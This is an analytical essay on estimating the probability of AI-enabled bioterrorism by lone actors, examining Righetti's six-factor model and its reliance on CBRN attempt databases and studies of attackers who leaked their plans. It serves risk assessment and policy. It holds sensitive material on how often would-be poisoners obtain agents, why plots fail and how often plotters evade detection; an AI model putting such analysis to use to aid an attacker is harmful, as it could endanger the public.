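# Estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse from the history of terrorism

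## What the estimate is for and how it is built

Catastrophic misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death. Nobody has yet done this with an engineered pathogen, so there is no historical frequency to use. Analysts instead estimate the probability from records of other terrorism, including lists of people who tried to obtain chemical or biological weapons, case studies of bombers and gunmen, court files, and counts of attacks and deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a worked estimate of this kind for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance.

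AI developers need the estimate to decide whether to delay releasing a model or pay for safeguards. Several of them test whether their models help people plan a biological attack or carry out work in virology. Suppose a controlled trial finds that, with a model's help, an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates can rebuild an influenza virus in a laboratory. The decision depends on how many deaths the safeguards would prevent and what they would cost, but the trial measures only how many more people can rebuild the virus. To estimate the deaths, developers also have to estimate how likely a graduate with that skill is to cause an epidemic.

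Small probabilities matter here because analysts multiply them by large harms. In Righetti's illustration, raising the annual chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year (0.5% of 300,000). Thresholds for action use similar units. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the British government's National Risk Register sorts threats by likelihood and impact. Judging an increase in risk requires a baseline, which is the risk before the new capability arrives. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that limits in model testing and in biological data make credible baselines hard to set.

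The historical record does not directly give a probability of catastrophic misuse. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a database of plots and attacks since 1990 by non-state actors with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Of its 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Known deaths from CBRN effects total 546 over the 35 years, though Binder thinks the real total is probably higher because public sources do not show how many people died in 28 of the attacks. By comparison, Righetti's scenario begins at 10,000 deaths from a single event.

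A record with no events does little to show which small probability is right, and it does not imply that the probability is zero. If the true chance were 0.15% a year, 35 years would pass without an event about 95% of the time. If it were 1% a year, nearly seven times as high, that would still happen about 70% of the time. Several more decades without an event would not settle which figure was closer.

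### Borrowing from other cases

We can get around this by breaking the event into steps and looking elsewhere for evidence on each one.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that an analyst judges similar enough to a new case to help estimate its probability. An analyst estimating whether a plot to poison a reservoir would succeed might use all past poison plots. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks that Binder counts, 28 used a biological agent, a base rate of about 10%. *Selection bias* is the error caused when recorded cases differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Plotters who quietly give up seldom make the news, so a list compiled from news reports will undercount abandoned plots.

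Often the comparison cases are clearly easier or harder than the new one. Their base rate can then serve only as a *bound*, a value that the true figure should not exceed (an upper bound) or fall below (a lower bound). Righetti gives an example from iGEM, an annual student competition in synthetic biology in which about half the participants win gold medals. The argument depends on two assumptions, that rebuilding a virus is harder than an iGEM project and that iGEM attracts unusually able students. If both hold, a novice's chance of rebuilding a virus should be under 50%.

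A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For example, a graduate who has already mastered the virology is presumably more likely to be able to run a secret laboratory than a randomly chosen graduate, because the people who get that far tend to be capable and stubborn. If they got that far by luck, the two probabilities are the same. A *credible interval* is the range within which an analyst puts the true value with a stated probability, here 90%. When Righetti writes that 89,000 people could engineer a virus [23,000 to 405,000], he means there is a 90% chance that the true number lies between the figures in brackets.

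### The scenario

Righetti limits the estimate to lone actors, which he defines as one person or a group of up to five acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, fits the definition. So does Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people in 2016 out of jihadist conviction but had no formal links with Islamic State. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and then turned to sarin gas, does not fit, because more than five of its members worked on the weapons.

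The estimate is for the use of a transmissible pathogen as a weapon, causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The 2009 swine flu killed enough people to meet that threshold. The anthrax letters would not count, because they killed five people and the disease did not spread from person to person.

The high expected death toll depends on transmission. Without it, Righetti estimates that reaching even 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten biological attacks a year, each killing over 100 people. He allows one exception, anthrax produced and dispersed on an industrial scale, but thinks it plausible only for better-resourced groups. He chose lone actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. Because the estimate excludes states, large organisations and non-transmissible agents,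 he suggests reading it as something like a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given capability.

### Six factors

The model is a single multiplication:

A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is laboratory success, O is operational success, R is the attempt rate, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups, because someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology and someone with no science degree differ at almost every step.

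| Factor | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: operational success, given L | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

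The *number of actors* comes from education and wealth statistics. For the doctorates, Righetti takes about 2,600 relevant American degrees a year and multiplies by 16 effective year-groups. There are 45 year-groups of working age, but he discounts the older ones because the field was smaller when they graduated and skills become outdated. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the world, which gives just under 90,000. He raised this to 150,000 after comparing it with unpublished estimates.

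*Laboratory success.* L is the chance that a person could rebuild a known virus in a working laboratory with no risk of police intervention. Experts' estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude. Righetti draws on an earlier expert assessment, error rates in other technical work, and a more recent survey. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that survey of 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction). Success also depends on how long someone keeps trying. Righetti estimates that about 32% of those who put in one month of effort would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

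*Operational success* (O) covers procurement, detection and delivery, which a laboratory trial leaves out. Righetti separates it from L partly for that reason. A study volunteer has a stocked bench and nobody looking for them, so the study's result would overstate what the same person could do in secret. The figures in the table are the share who succeed, although Righetti's summary tables label that row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped".

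The attempt rate, R, is the number of people who, in a given year, put at least a month of serious effort into making a virus as a weapon. Righetti sets the rate for doctorate-holders at ten times the rate for science graduates. He argues that doctorate-holders are more likely to think of making such a weapon and that people are more willing to try when they expect to succeed.

He estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three rough judgements: a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that an epidemic then starts. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20% [10% to 40%]. Because this reasoning is sensitive, he publishes less of it than he does for the other factors.

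*Deaths.* D comes from the history of natural epidemics, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

Multiplying the first three rows down each column gives 19,500 capable doctorate-holders, 52,000 capable science graduates and 26,000 others, or 97,500 people in all. Applying the attempt rates gives about 0.0077 attacks a year, roughly one every 130 years. A fifth of those become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year. Doctorate-holders are a fifth of the capable people in this calculation but account for about three-quarters of the attacks.

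Righetti does not rely on single values. He gives each factor a probability distribution, draws one value from each at random, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the answers supplies the credible intervals. His baseline results are:

- 89,000 people able to engineer a virus [23,000 to 405,000];
- a 0.15% chance per year of an epidemic that a lone actor causes [0.02% to 1.4%];
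- 2,000 expected deaths per year [146 to 35,000].

The probability rises to about 1% a year in his main scenario of AI assistance.

The last of the three baseline figures, 2,000 deaths a year, is the median of the simulated results. Multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives a higher figure, 3,750 a year, because 2.5 million behaves like a mean. Righetti models deaths with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and a lognormal running from 100,000 to 10 million has a median of only about 1 million. The average loss per year, which cost-benefit calculations normally use, should therefore be well above 2,000.

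Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and arrived at similar medians, though individuals disagreed widely. They had seen Righetti's numbers, so the similar medians are weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

### Where the terrorism data come in

Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of actors and for deaths, where he can use censuses, surveys and centuries of epidemics. He rates it as middling for operational success and poor for laboratory success, the attempt rate and the chance of an epidemic. Records of terrorism bear mainly on two of these six factors, operational success and the attempt rate. They also bear indirectly on laboratory success, because part of the evidence on how long people keep trying comes from the planning times of past bomb plots and biological crimes.

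To estimate the attempt rate, Righetti needs to know how many people set out to do something comparable. To estimate operational success, he needs to know what share of technically able people would get past the practical obstacles. Nobody has collected data on that share. He uses four kinds of record that researchers assembled for other purposes, and he has to make an assumption to connect each one to his question.

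The first is the database of attempts that Binder describes, maintained by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. According to the university's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, its purpose was to give the study of CBRN terrorism an empirical basis. It records who pursues such weapons, which agents they choose and what results. Righetti uses the share of attempts in which the perpetrators acquired the weapon as a proxy for operational success.

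Studies of leakage, an attacker's disclosure of an intention or plan before the act, have a more practical aim. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, coded 198 variables for 55 lone actors in Europe and North America to learn how such people plan and prepare, so that police and intelligence services could spot them earlier. To use their work, Righetti assumes that someone who discloses specific plans would fail.

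Survival time is the time from a plotter's first known preparation to arrest or another end point. In *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2015) measured it using 264 completed or prevented incidents from American federal cases since 1980. They compared lone actors with group members on survival time, amount of preparation, and where they lived in relation to their targets. Righetti thinks a long survival time suggests that avoiding detection may not be much of a barrier.

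Lethality figures come from the Global Terrorism Database, also at START, which covers attacks worldwide from 1970. START's *Using GTD* describes the database's primary purpose as helping researchers understand terrorism, but Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security agency, collected the incidents from 1970 to 1997 to assess risks for American businesses. Righetti treats the share of attacks that kill anyone as a sign of how competently terrorists plan, assuming that most attackers meant to kill.

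## Databases of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

Righetti bases his estimate of operational success on the share of terrorists seeking a CBRN weapon who obtained one. He takes the numbers from START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding which cases to count.

### How START builds the event database

The database began as Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors, or POICN. START's researchers had looked for existing data and found little they could use. According to the University of Maryland, some older lists covered only biological incidents over a short period, others recorded too little detail about each case, and most treated every source as equally reliable.

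An incident qualifies if someone acting independently of a state deliberately planned, threatened or carried out violence with a CBRN agent, at least partly for ideological reasons. START leaves out poisonings for money or revenge unless the target or the context suggests a political or religious element.

The events differ greatly in how far they got. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) lists the categories as proto-plots, plots, attempted acquisitions, and actual or attempted use. A proto-plot is an event that might lay the groundwork for a plot, but no source shows that a plot existed. Examples are the discovery of a chemical weapons manual and news that a terrorist group has hired a scientist with a relevant speciality.

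START works only from public material, mostly news stories, with some court documents and government reports. Its researchers do not interview investigators. To try to make up for these limits, coders rate each source for objectivity and competence (Ackerman and Pinson 2016, *Speaking Truth to Sources*). A source that scores low on either does not count as corroboration, and coders then count the independent sources that are left. Two newspapers with the same bias do not count as independent, and neither do two articles from the same publisher.

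An event with only one independent source gets the lowest of three credibility ratings. An event with two gets the middle rating, and the highest requires either three independent sources or two with opposing biases. In 2016, just over half the events had the highest rating. A separate code marks events that remain unclear even when the reports agree. In one case, dozens of people died of a disease, and nobody could establish whether it was a natural outbreak or an attack.

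These ratings substantially affect the results. When Ackerman and Pinson compared all 449 events that START had coded for 1990 to 2010 with only the best-sourced ones, the apprehension rate differed by 13 percentage points. Including the less well-sourced events more than doubled the number of events in Russia and Eastern Europe in which someone possessed a weapon. Righetti's total of 581 is close to the full size of the database, so it evidently includes events that rest on a single report.

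The total has not grown steadily. Breiger and colleagues gave it as 534 events in 2016. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, gave 517 for the years 1990 to 2017, so START must have removed or merged more cases than it added. The team later put the database online under its present name, collected new cases up to June 2024, and searched back to January 2000 for any it had missed, which brought the total to the 593 events that Binder describes. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* gives 31 December 2024 as the date of the last update. No year since 2017 has more than ten events, but Binder notes that cases often become public only after a delay, so part of that decline may disappear as late reports come in.

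START also keeps two companion databases. The actor database describes 541 people who pursued or used CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, including people with purely criminal motives. The criminal event database is a prototype with 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023.

The companion databases show some of what the ideology rule leaves out. Individuals were responsible for 87% of the criminal events but only 14% of the ideological ones. Twelve individuals in the actor database carried out plots that killed five or more people, 203 in all, and all twelve had criminal motives. Binder concludes that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Righetti's scenario covers lone actors with any motive, and trained biologists account for most of the risk he calculates. The event database therefore includes few of the people who contribute most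 to his estimate.

### From 263 of 581 to 10 of 48

In the full database, Righetti counts 263 successes in 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, or 45%. Most of these cases are weak evidence about his scenario, which involves a lone biologist. About three-quarters of the events in START's data involve a chemical agent, and Binder finds that at least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Righetti therefore narrows the cases to individuals, then to biological agents, then to both.

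| Cases | Obtained a weapon | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 263 of 581 | 45% | 41% to 49% |
| Individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% | 17% to 36% |
| Biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% | 14% to 28% |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% | 12% to 34% |

Righetti gives the percentages without intervals. A *Wilson interval*, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, shows how far a percentage could be off through chance alone. If x of n attempts succeeded, the interval contains every true success rate p that satisfies

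|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed share and the true rate. If the true rate were 34%, we would expect about 16 successes in 48 attempts, give or take 3.3, so the observed 10 would be about two standard errors too low. If the true rate were 12%, we would expect between five and six, give or take 2.2, so 10 would be about two standard errors too high. A true rate below 12% or above 34% would therefore make the observed result surprising. The more familiar textbook interval uses a standard error calculated from the observed share instead. It is unreliable in small samples, and after no successes in 48 attempts it would contain only zero.

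When Righetti narrows the data from 581 cases to 48, the interval widens from 8 percentage points to 23. The remaining cases look more like his scenario, but he can estimate their outcomes less precisely. The interval also accounts for much less of the uncertainty than his credible intervals do. It reflects chance variation in a sample of this size, but not uncertainty about whether START found the right cases or whether those cases resemble an attempt to build a virus.

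The last two rows of the table agree closely, partly because both include the same ten successes. Subtracting one row from another separates individuals from everyone else, and their success rates at obtaining biological weapons are still almost the same, at 21% for individuals and 20% (16 of 82 attempts) for everyone else. With chemical and other agents, individuals succeeded less often, in 11 of 34 attempts (32%), compared with 226 of 417 (54%) for everyone else.

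The definition of obtaining a weapon is also unclear. Binder counts 284 attacks or attempted attacks, 21 more than Righetti's count of acquisitions, in a version of the database with only 12 more events. Acquisitions should outnumber attacks, because someone who attacks with a chemical has normally got hold of it first. Perhaps Righetti coded acquisition more strictly, or some attempted attacks went ahead without a working agent. The denominator of the success rate also includes plots and proto-plots in which nobody may have tried to buy or make anything, and removing those would raise the rate.

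Breiger and colleagues doubt that the events belong to one population. Their examples include an attempted suicide bombing of chemical tanks at an Israeli port, containers of mustard gas buried by a roadside in Grozny, and a private inquiry to a Bulgarian businessman about spent nuclear fuel. The Wilson interval assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is plainly not true here.

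In their own analysis, they grouped 175 well-sourced events from 1998 to 2011 by similar features. One group consisted entirely of cases involving lone perpetrators in the United States and biological agents. Most of these perpetrators possessed the agent, a share well above 21%. American cases may be different, or the best-sourced cases may be the ones that reached court, where the seized material was itself the evidence. If the second explanation is right, a stricter standard for sources would remove doubtful cases but worsen the bias towards successes.

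Righetti also uses an older count from Seth Carus's survey of the use of biological agents in the twentieth century. Carus found 14 terrorist perpetrators interested in biological weapons, of whom eight, or 57%, acquired them (Wilson interval 33% to 79%). Righetti treats 57% as an upper bound and expects it to be too high for his purpose.

The two intervals barely overlap. A gap as large as that between 21% and 57% would be unlikely if both lists came from the same process, so they probably measure different things. Carus counted perpetrators, while START counts events, including early plots. A list of 14 names for a whole century may also favour groups that got far enough for historians to notice them. Averaging the two figures would make little sense, since nothing suggests that their errors cancel out.

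### Failures that nobody recorded

Righetti expects databases like START's to over-represent successes, because an acquisition is easier to observe than an attempt. The 48 lone biological cases include 10 successes and 38 failures, a success rate of 21%. If START found every success but only half the failures, there were actually 76 failures, and the success rate was 10 in 86, or 12%. If it found only a tenth of the failures, there were 380, and the rate was 10 in 390, or under 3%.

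START may have missed successes too. Someone could make a toxin, tell nobody and eventually throw it away. If START records a share *a* of acquisitions and a share *f* of failures, then

true success rate = (10/*a*) ÷ (10/*a* + 38/*f*)

| Acquisitions recorded | Failures recorded | True acquisitions | True failures | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| All | Half | 10 | 76 | 12% |
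| All | A tenth | 10 | 380 | 3% |
| Half | All | 20 | 38 | 34% |
| Half | Half | 20 | 76 | 21% |
| Half | A tenth | 20 | 380 | 5% |

Only the ratio of *f* to *a* affects the answer. A database that misses nine cases in ten still gives the right rate if it misses successes and failures equally often. But if failures are only half as likely as successes to be recorded, the corrected estimate falls to the bottom of the Wilson interval, and a larger gap puts it below the interval. Uncertainty about recording is therefore larger than the uncertainty from having only 48 cases, and collecting more cases the same way would not reduce it.

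These databases may omit many failures. Only 32 of Binder's 593 events are abandoned plots. Righetti finds only three proto-plots and thinks this is too few. He also compares public reports with expert opinion on ricin, a plant toxin. About eight ricin incidents in the United States have become public this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year form the intention to use it, which is over 30 times as many. This suggests that the database could be recording only a tenth of failures. It does not show that the database misses 97% of them, because intending to use ricin is far short of trying to get it and the experts were offering an impression.

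The failures most likely to be missing are those of people who quietly gave up, since an arrest usually leaves a court file or a news story. Righetti's estimate of laboratory success already allows for giving up, with only 8% of those who start still trying after a year. If an analyst also adds these people to the failures when correcting operational success, the model counts them twice. The 3% figure may be a fair estimate of how often a would-be poisoner ends up with a poison, but it is probably much too low as an estimate of how often a technically capable person overcomes the practical obstacles.

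Police stings also affect the count. When an undercover officer poses as a seller and arrests the buyer, the case looks like a failed acquisition. That label is correct for buyers who would never have found a real seller. Others might have found one, and a few might have done nothing without the officer's encouragement. Both kinds of case make the recorded success rate lower than it would have been without the sting. Coding the officer's harmless substitute as an acquisition would raise the rate instead. Whether to correct for stings depends on the question. Righetti treats arrest as a genuine operational failure, and on that view these cases should stay in if police would be as likely to catch someone trying to make a virus.

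Hoaxes and rumours can lower the estimated success rate by adding failed plots that never existed, or raise it by adding false reports that a group has a weapon. Ackerman and Pinson found that many reports of possession in Russia and Eastern Europe had weak sources, which suggests that false reports of possession could be common there.

### What counts as one attempt

The number of attempts in a database depends heavily on the unit of counting, as the case of Aum Shinrikyo shows. The Japanese cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax weapons in the early 1990s, and both efforts failed. Righetti relies for this account on a 2012 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues. They proposed that the anthrax work failed because the cult's members lacked hands-on laboratory skill. The botulinum work may have failed because of contamination, and attempts to spray the product also failed.

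The cult's attempts are one failure if we count groups, two if we count agents, and many more if we count every batch or release. Some of these may not be failures to obtain a weapon, since the cult had material that it tried to use as one. A coder who asks whether the group possessed an agent could therefore reach a different answer from one who asks whether the agent worked.

Whether one counts attempts or perpetrators matters much more in a small sample than in a large one. If, for illustration, ten of the 104 failed biological attempts in Righetti's count were Aum's, counting the cult once would raise the success rate only from 20% to 21%. But if one of Carus's six unsuccessful perpetrators had tried ten times, counting each try would lower the success rate from 57% (8 of 14) to 35% (8 of 23).

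Repeated events also make the data look more informative than they are. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, nearly 4% of the database. Any uncertainty interval that treats these 22 events as independent trials will be too narrow.

The right unit for operational success depends on what the model's other factors measure. Righetti's attempt rate counts people rather than tries, so operational success should refer to one person's sustained effort, including repeat tries. If each try independently had a 20% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Aum's record is a reason to doubt that tries are independent. The cult kept failing despite having money, time and several people working on the problem, probably because its members had the same gaps in their skills each time.

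### From toxins to viruses

Most of the biological cases involve toxins rather than infectious agents. In his work on the attempt rate, Righetti again counts 48 people who pursued biological agents, apparently the same cases, and notes that only 13 involved something other than a toxin. Toxins are poisons produced by living things. They do not multiply in the body or spread from person to person, and acquiring one may have more in common with ordinary poisoning than with virology. START has recorded no attack or attempted attack using a biological agent other than a toxin since 2011.

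Righetti does not give the number of successes among the 13 cases. If there were three, close to the overall rate, the Wilson interval would run from 8% to 50%. The 13 cases may not involve a virus, let alone one built in a laboratory, so filtering further would leave very few.

Attempts to acquire toxins provide very little evidence about the technical work of engineering a virus. They might provide some about the practical side, since a person who makes ricin also has to get materials and avoid arrest, but the database does not separate the two. Binder finds that non-state actors in general lack significant chemical or biological skills, so many of the 38 failures were probably technical, as Aum's seem to have been. Righetti has already counted technical failure under laboratory success, so counting it again under operational success makes the estimated chance of an epidemic too low.

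The figure of 10 of 48 overstates the share of people who would get through every practical step, because a person who has acquired an agent still has to deliver it. Righetti himself argues that the ratio may be too pessimistic, because many of the recorded attempts involved closely monitored substances such as sarin, and general biological equipment may be easier to acquire. That objection is fair for the 45% figure but weaker for the 48 biological cases, since sarin is a chemical weapon.

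Righetti uses a figure of about 20% from START's data as one of several inputs, which seems a reasonable reading of the current record. The record supports the claim that lone actors who seek biological weapons usually fail to get them. It gives much weaker support to any particular figure for people who already have the technical ability, because it includes hardly any such people.

### Learning from abandoned plots

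A success rate treats all failures alike, whether the plotter lost interest after a week, could not make the agent or was arrested with a working weapon. These failures have very different implications for operational success. Binder argues that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. He thinks including them in the database could also show more about what terrorists intended and how they chose their targets.

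Binder identifies 32 plots that the perpetrators abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In 2016 a couple based in Britain planned a ricin attack and then turned to a bomb. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then went back to a chemical weapon before the authorities stopped it. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have considered CBRN weapons and given up, though nobody has shown this. Such cases would be further failures missing from the CBRN databases, because they would be recorded as bombings or shootings.

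To use abandoned plots properly, an analyst would need to know why each one ended and what the people involved could do. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) used a forerunner of the actor database to examine how far perpetrators got and why they failed. Public sources seldom give much detail. The current actor database lacks the education level of 393 of its 541 people, which Righetti would need to tell a capable biologist from a novice. Binder thinks interviews with imprisoned or released perpetrators could make the database considerably more valuable. START has not done them, because they would be expensive and raise ethical problems with human-subjects research.

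## Studies of attackers who revealed their plans

Researchers know more about bombers and gunmen than about would-be poisoners, because bombers and gunmen usually leave a court file, news coverage and acquaintances who will talk. Several teams have used this material to measure how often attackers reveal their plans beforehand.

Righetti uses leakage to estimate an upper limit on operational success. He assumes that everyone who reveals specifics fails, so the share who succeed cannot exceed the share who reveal none. Schuurman and colleagues found that 26% of lone actors divulged specific intentions, which gives a limit of 74%. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) reported that 21% shared some details of the attack, which gives 79%. Righetti lists the result as "<75%" in his summary.

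He also cites a figure of 76% from Hamm and Spaaij's *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (2015) but leaves it out of the calculation. The same subtraction would give a ceiling of 24%, which is below his estimate of operational success for every group in the model.

### Whom the researchers studied and what they counted

Schuurman and colleagues started from a list of 119 lone actors that Gill, Horgan and Deckert had compiled for a 2014 study. They ranked the cases by how much information existed about the planning and kept 43. They then added 12 more, eight of them Dutch, and obtained police files for five of the Dutch cases. They defined leakage as divulging a motivation or capability for violence, intentionally or not.

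The researchers coded several degrees of leakage. Of the 55 people, 86% told others about their radical convictions, and 58% led others to think they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent. A third expressed a wish to commit an unspecified attack. Another measure found that 26% (14 people; Wilson interval 16% to 38%) divulged specific intentions, such as a plan to kill a particular person. The researchers found no information either way for about four others.

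Ellis and colleagues used public reporting on 98 plots in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014, with data on 120 people. They defined leakage as any sign of extreme views or of an intention to act that reached a third party, and found that 46% leaked.

The 21% figure needs correcting because it must be a share of the people who leaked, not of the whole sample. Ellis and colleagues divide leakage into three forms. In 35% of cases the person revealed only an extremist ideology, in 44% some intention to act, and in 21% some details of the attack. These add up to 100%, but only 46% of the sample leaked at all. The people who shared details were therefore 21% of 46%, or about 10% of the sample. Righetti's method would then give a ceiling of 90% from this study, not 79%.

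Hamm and Spaaij list 98 American cases from 1940 to 2013. They excluded 15 police stings from the main analysis because each involved more than one person. That left 38 people from before the attacks of September 2001 and 45 from after. In the earlier group 84% revealed their plans, compared with 76% in the later group and about 80% overall.

Hamm and Spaaij measured "broadcasting intent", which means making a statement that refers to a coming attack or implies one, sometimes only hours beforehand. The statement could be a text message, a letter to an editor or a remark at a protest rally. The 76% are people who signalled violence, though often without saying what they would do. Righetti's phrase for this, "some kind of leakage behaviour", makes it sound as if they had only aired extreme opinions.

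Gill, Horgan and Deckert found that other people knew of the person's extremist ideology in 79% of their 119 cases. Family or friends knew of the intent to engage in terrorism in 64% of cases, and others knew specifics of the preparation in 58%.

| What counts as leaking | Sample | Share who leaked | Ceiling by Righetti's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared some details of the attack | 120 in Europe | 10% | 90% |
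| Divulged specific intentions | 55 in Europe and North America | 26% | 74% |
| Revealed an intention to act, or details | 120 in Europe | 30% | 70% |
| Spoke of an unspecified attack | 55 in Europe and North America | 33% | 67% |
| Any leak, including extreme views | 120 in Europe | 46% | 54% |
| Others knew specifics of the preparation | 119 on Gill's list | 58% | 42% |
| Family or friends knew of the intent | 119 on Gill's list | 64% | 36% |
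| Stated or implied a coming attack | 45 in the United States | 76% | 24% |
| Shared radical convictions | 55 in Europe and North America | 86% | 14% |

The three studies that Righetti cites range from 21% to 76%, probably mostly because they define leaking differently. Among the same 55 people, the share who leaked varies even more, from 26% to 86%, depending on what counts. Gill's list supplied 43 of those 55 people. Gill, Horgan and Deckert counted cases where other people knew specifics, however they learned them, and got 58%, while Schuurman and colleagues counted only specifics that the attacker had divulged and got 26%.

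Researchers even disagree about individual attackers. Hamm and Spaaij cite Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as an important case of broadcasting intent, while Schuurman and colleagues cite him as an example of someone who avoided leakage.

Righetti has a reason to prefer the low figures, because his assumption is about people who leak specifics and is much less plausible for people who only voice opinions. But the 58% from Gill, Horgan and Deckert is also about specifics, and it would lower the ceiling to 42%, well below the 65% he assigns to people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

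### When the ceiling holds

Even with the right leakage figure, subtracting it from 100% gives a valid ceiling only under certain conditions. Let L be the share of plotters who leak, c₁ the chance that a leaker fails, and c₂ the chance that a quiet plotter fails. Then

share who succeed = 1 − L × c₁ − (1 − L) × c₂

Righetti's ceiling is 1 − L. The share who succeed stays at or below it only if

L × (1 − c₁) ≤ (1 − L) × c₂

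The left side is the share of all plotters who leak and still succeed, and the right side is the share who stay quiet and fail. If every leaker fails, the left side is zero and the ceiling always holds. Otherwise, the ceiling holds only if at least as many quiet plotters fail as leakers succeed. If L is 26% and half the leakers fail, the left side is 13% of all plotters, so c₂ must be at least 13/74, or about 18%.

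| Share who leak (L) | Minimum c₂ if 25% of leakers fail | If 50% fail | If 75% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 26% | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| 58% | Impossible | 69% | 35% |
| 76% | Impossible | Impossible | 79% |

The condition gets harder to meet as more people leak. If 76% of plotters leak, at least 68% of those leakers would have to fail for the 24% ceiling to hold, even if every quiet plotter failed too. This is a better reason to set the 76% figure aside than the vagueness of the leaks.

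At least 18% of quiet plotters could easily fail when trying to build a virus, through bad procurement, a contaminated workspace or a botched release. So 74% is probably a safe ceiling for operational success, but mainly because the work is hard. A ceiling based on leakage alone requires setting c₂, the failure rate among quiet plotters, to zero. If half the leakers fail, that ceiling is 87%. With the corrected European leakage rate of 10%, it rises to 95%, which hardly constrains the estimate.

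### Leakers who attacked anyway

None of the three studies Righetti cites reports how often leakers failed compared with plotters who kept quiet. But the figures from Schuurman and colleagues can be used to calculate the minimum share of people who attacked after some kinds of leakage. In their sample, 74% carried out an attack, and police arrested the rest in advanced stages of preparation. Since 86% had shared their convictions, at least 60% of the sample must have both shared their convictions and attacked (86 + 74 − 100). That is at least 70% of those who shared their convictions. By the same arithmetic, at least 55% of those who had made others suspicious attacked too.

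This calculation gives no minimum for the 26% who divulged specifics, because all 14 of them, or none, could have been among those arrested. Attacks did not always succeed either, as 13% failed during execution. Still, carelessness clearly did not stop most of these plots. Only 26% of the sample took measures to keep the plot secret, and 27% were under suspicion of terrorism while still planning.

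The attackers Hamm and Spaaij count as broadcasting their intent include some of the most persistent in American history. Kaczynski carried out 16 bombings over 17 years, and Joseph Paul Franklin, a racist serial killer, carried out an estimated 23 attacks in four years. Sometimes the warning comes too late to prevent the attack. Paul Ciancia sent his brother a text message that suggested suicide on the morning of his 2013 shooting at Los Angeles airport. Their father called the police, who reached Ciancia's apartment about 45 minutes after the shooting had begun.

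The young man who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, had been referred to government prevention programmes three times before the attack, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a 2025 review. A referral for worrying behaviour is weaker evidence than a disclosed plan, but the case shows that official attention does not always prevent an attack.

United States court records allow a direct but small comparison, covering 31 people convicted over plots inspired by Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. Two of the 26 who leaked their plans began an attack, as did three of the five who did not leak. Taken at face value, these figures put c₁ at 92% and c₂ at 40%. Righetti's ceiling holds exactly, because the number of leakers who attacked equals the number of non-leakers who did not.

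These figures probably make leaking look more dangerous to the plotter than it is. Undercover FBI agents had been in contact with 22 of the 26 leakers and with none of the five who did not leak, so in many cases the undercover operation produced some of the recorded leakage. Most of the 22 had also leaked to someone else. The sample includes only people who were convicted, so it leaves out anyone who died in an attack, such as Omar Mateen.

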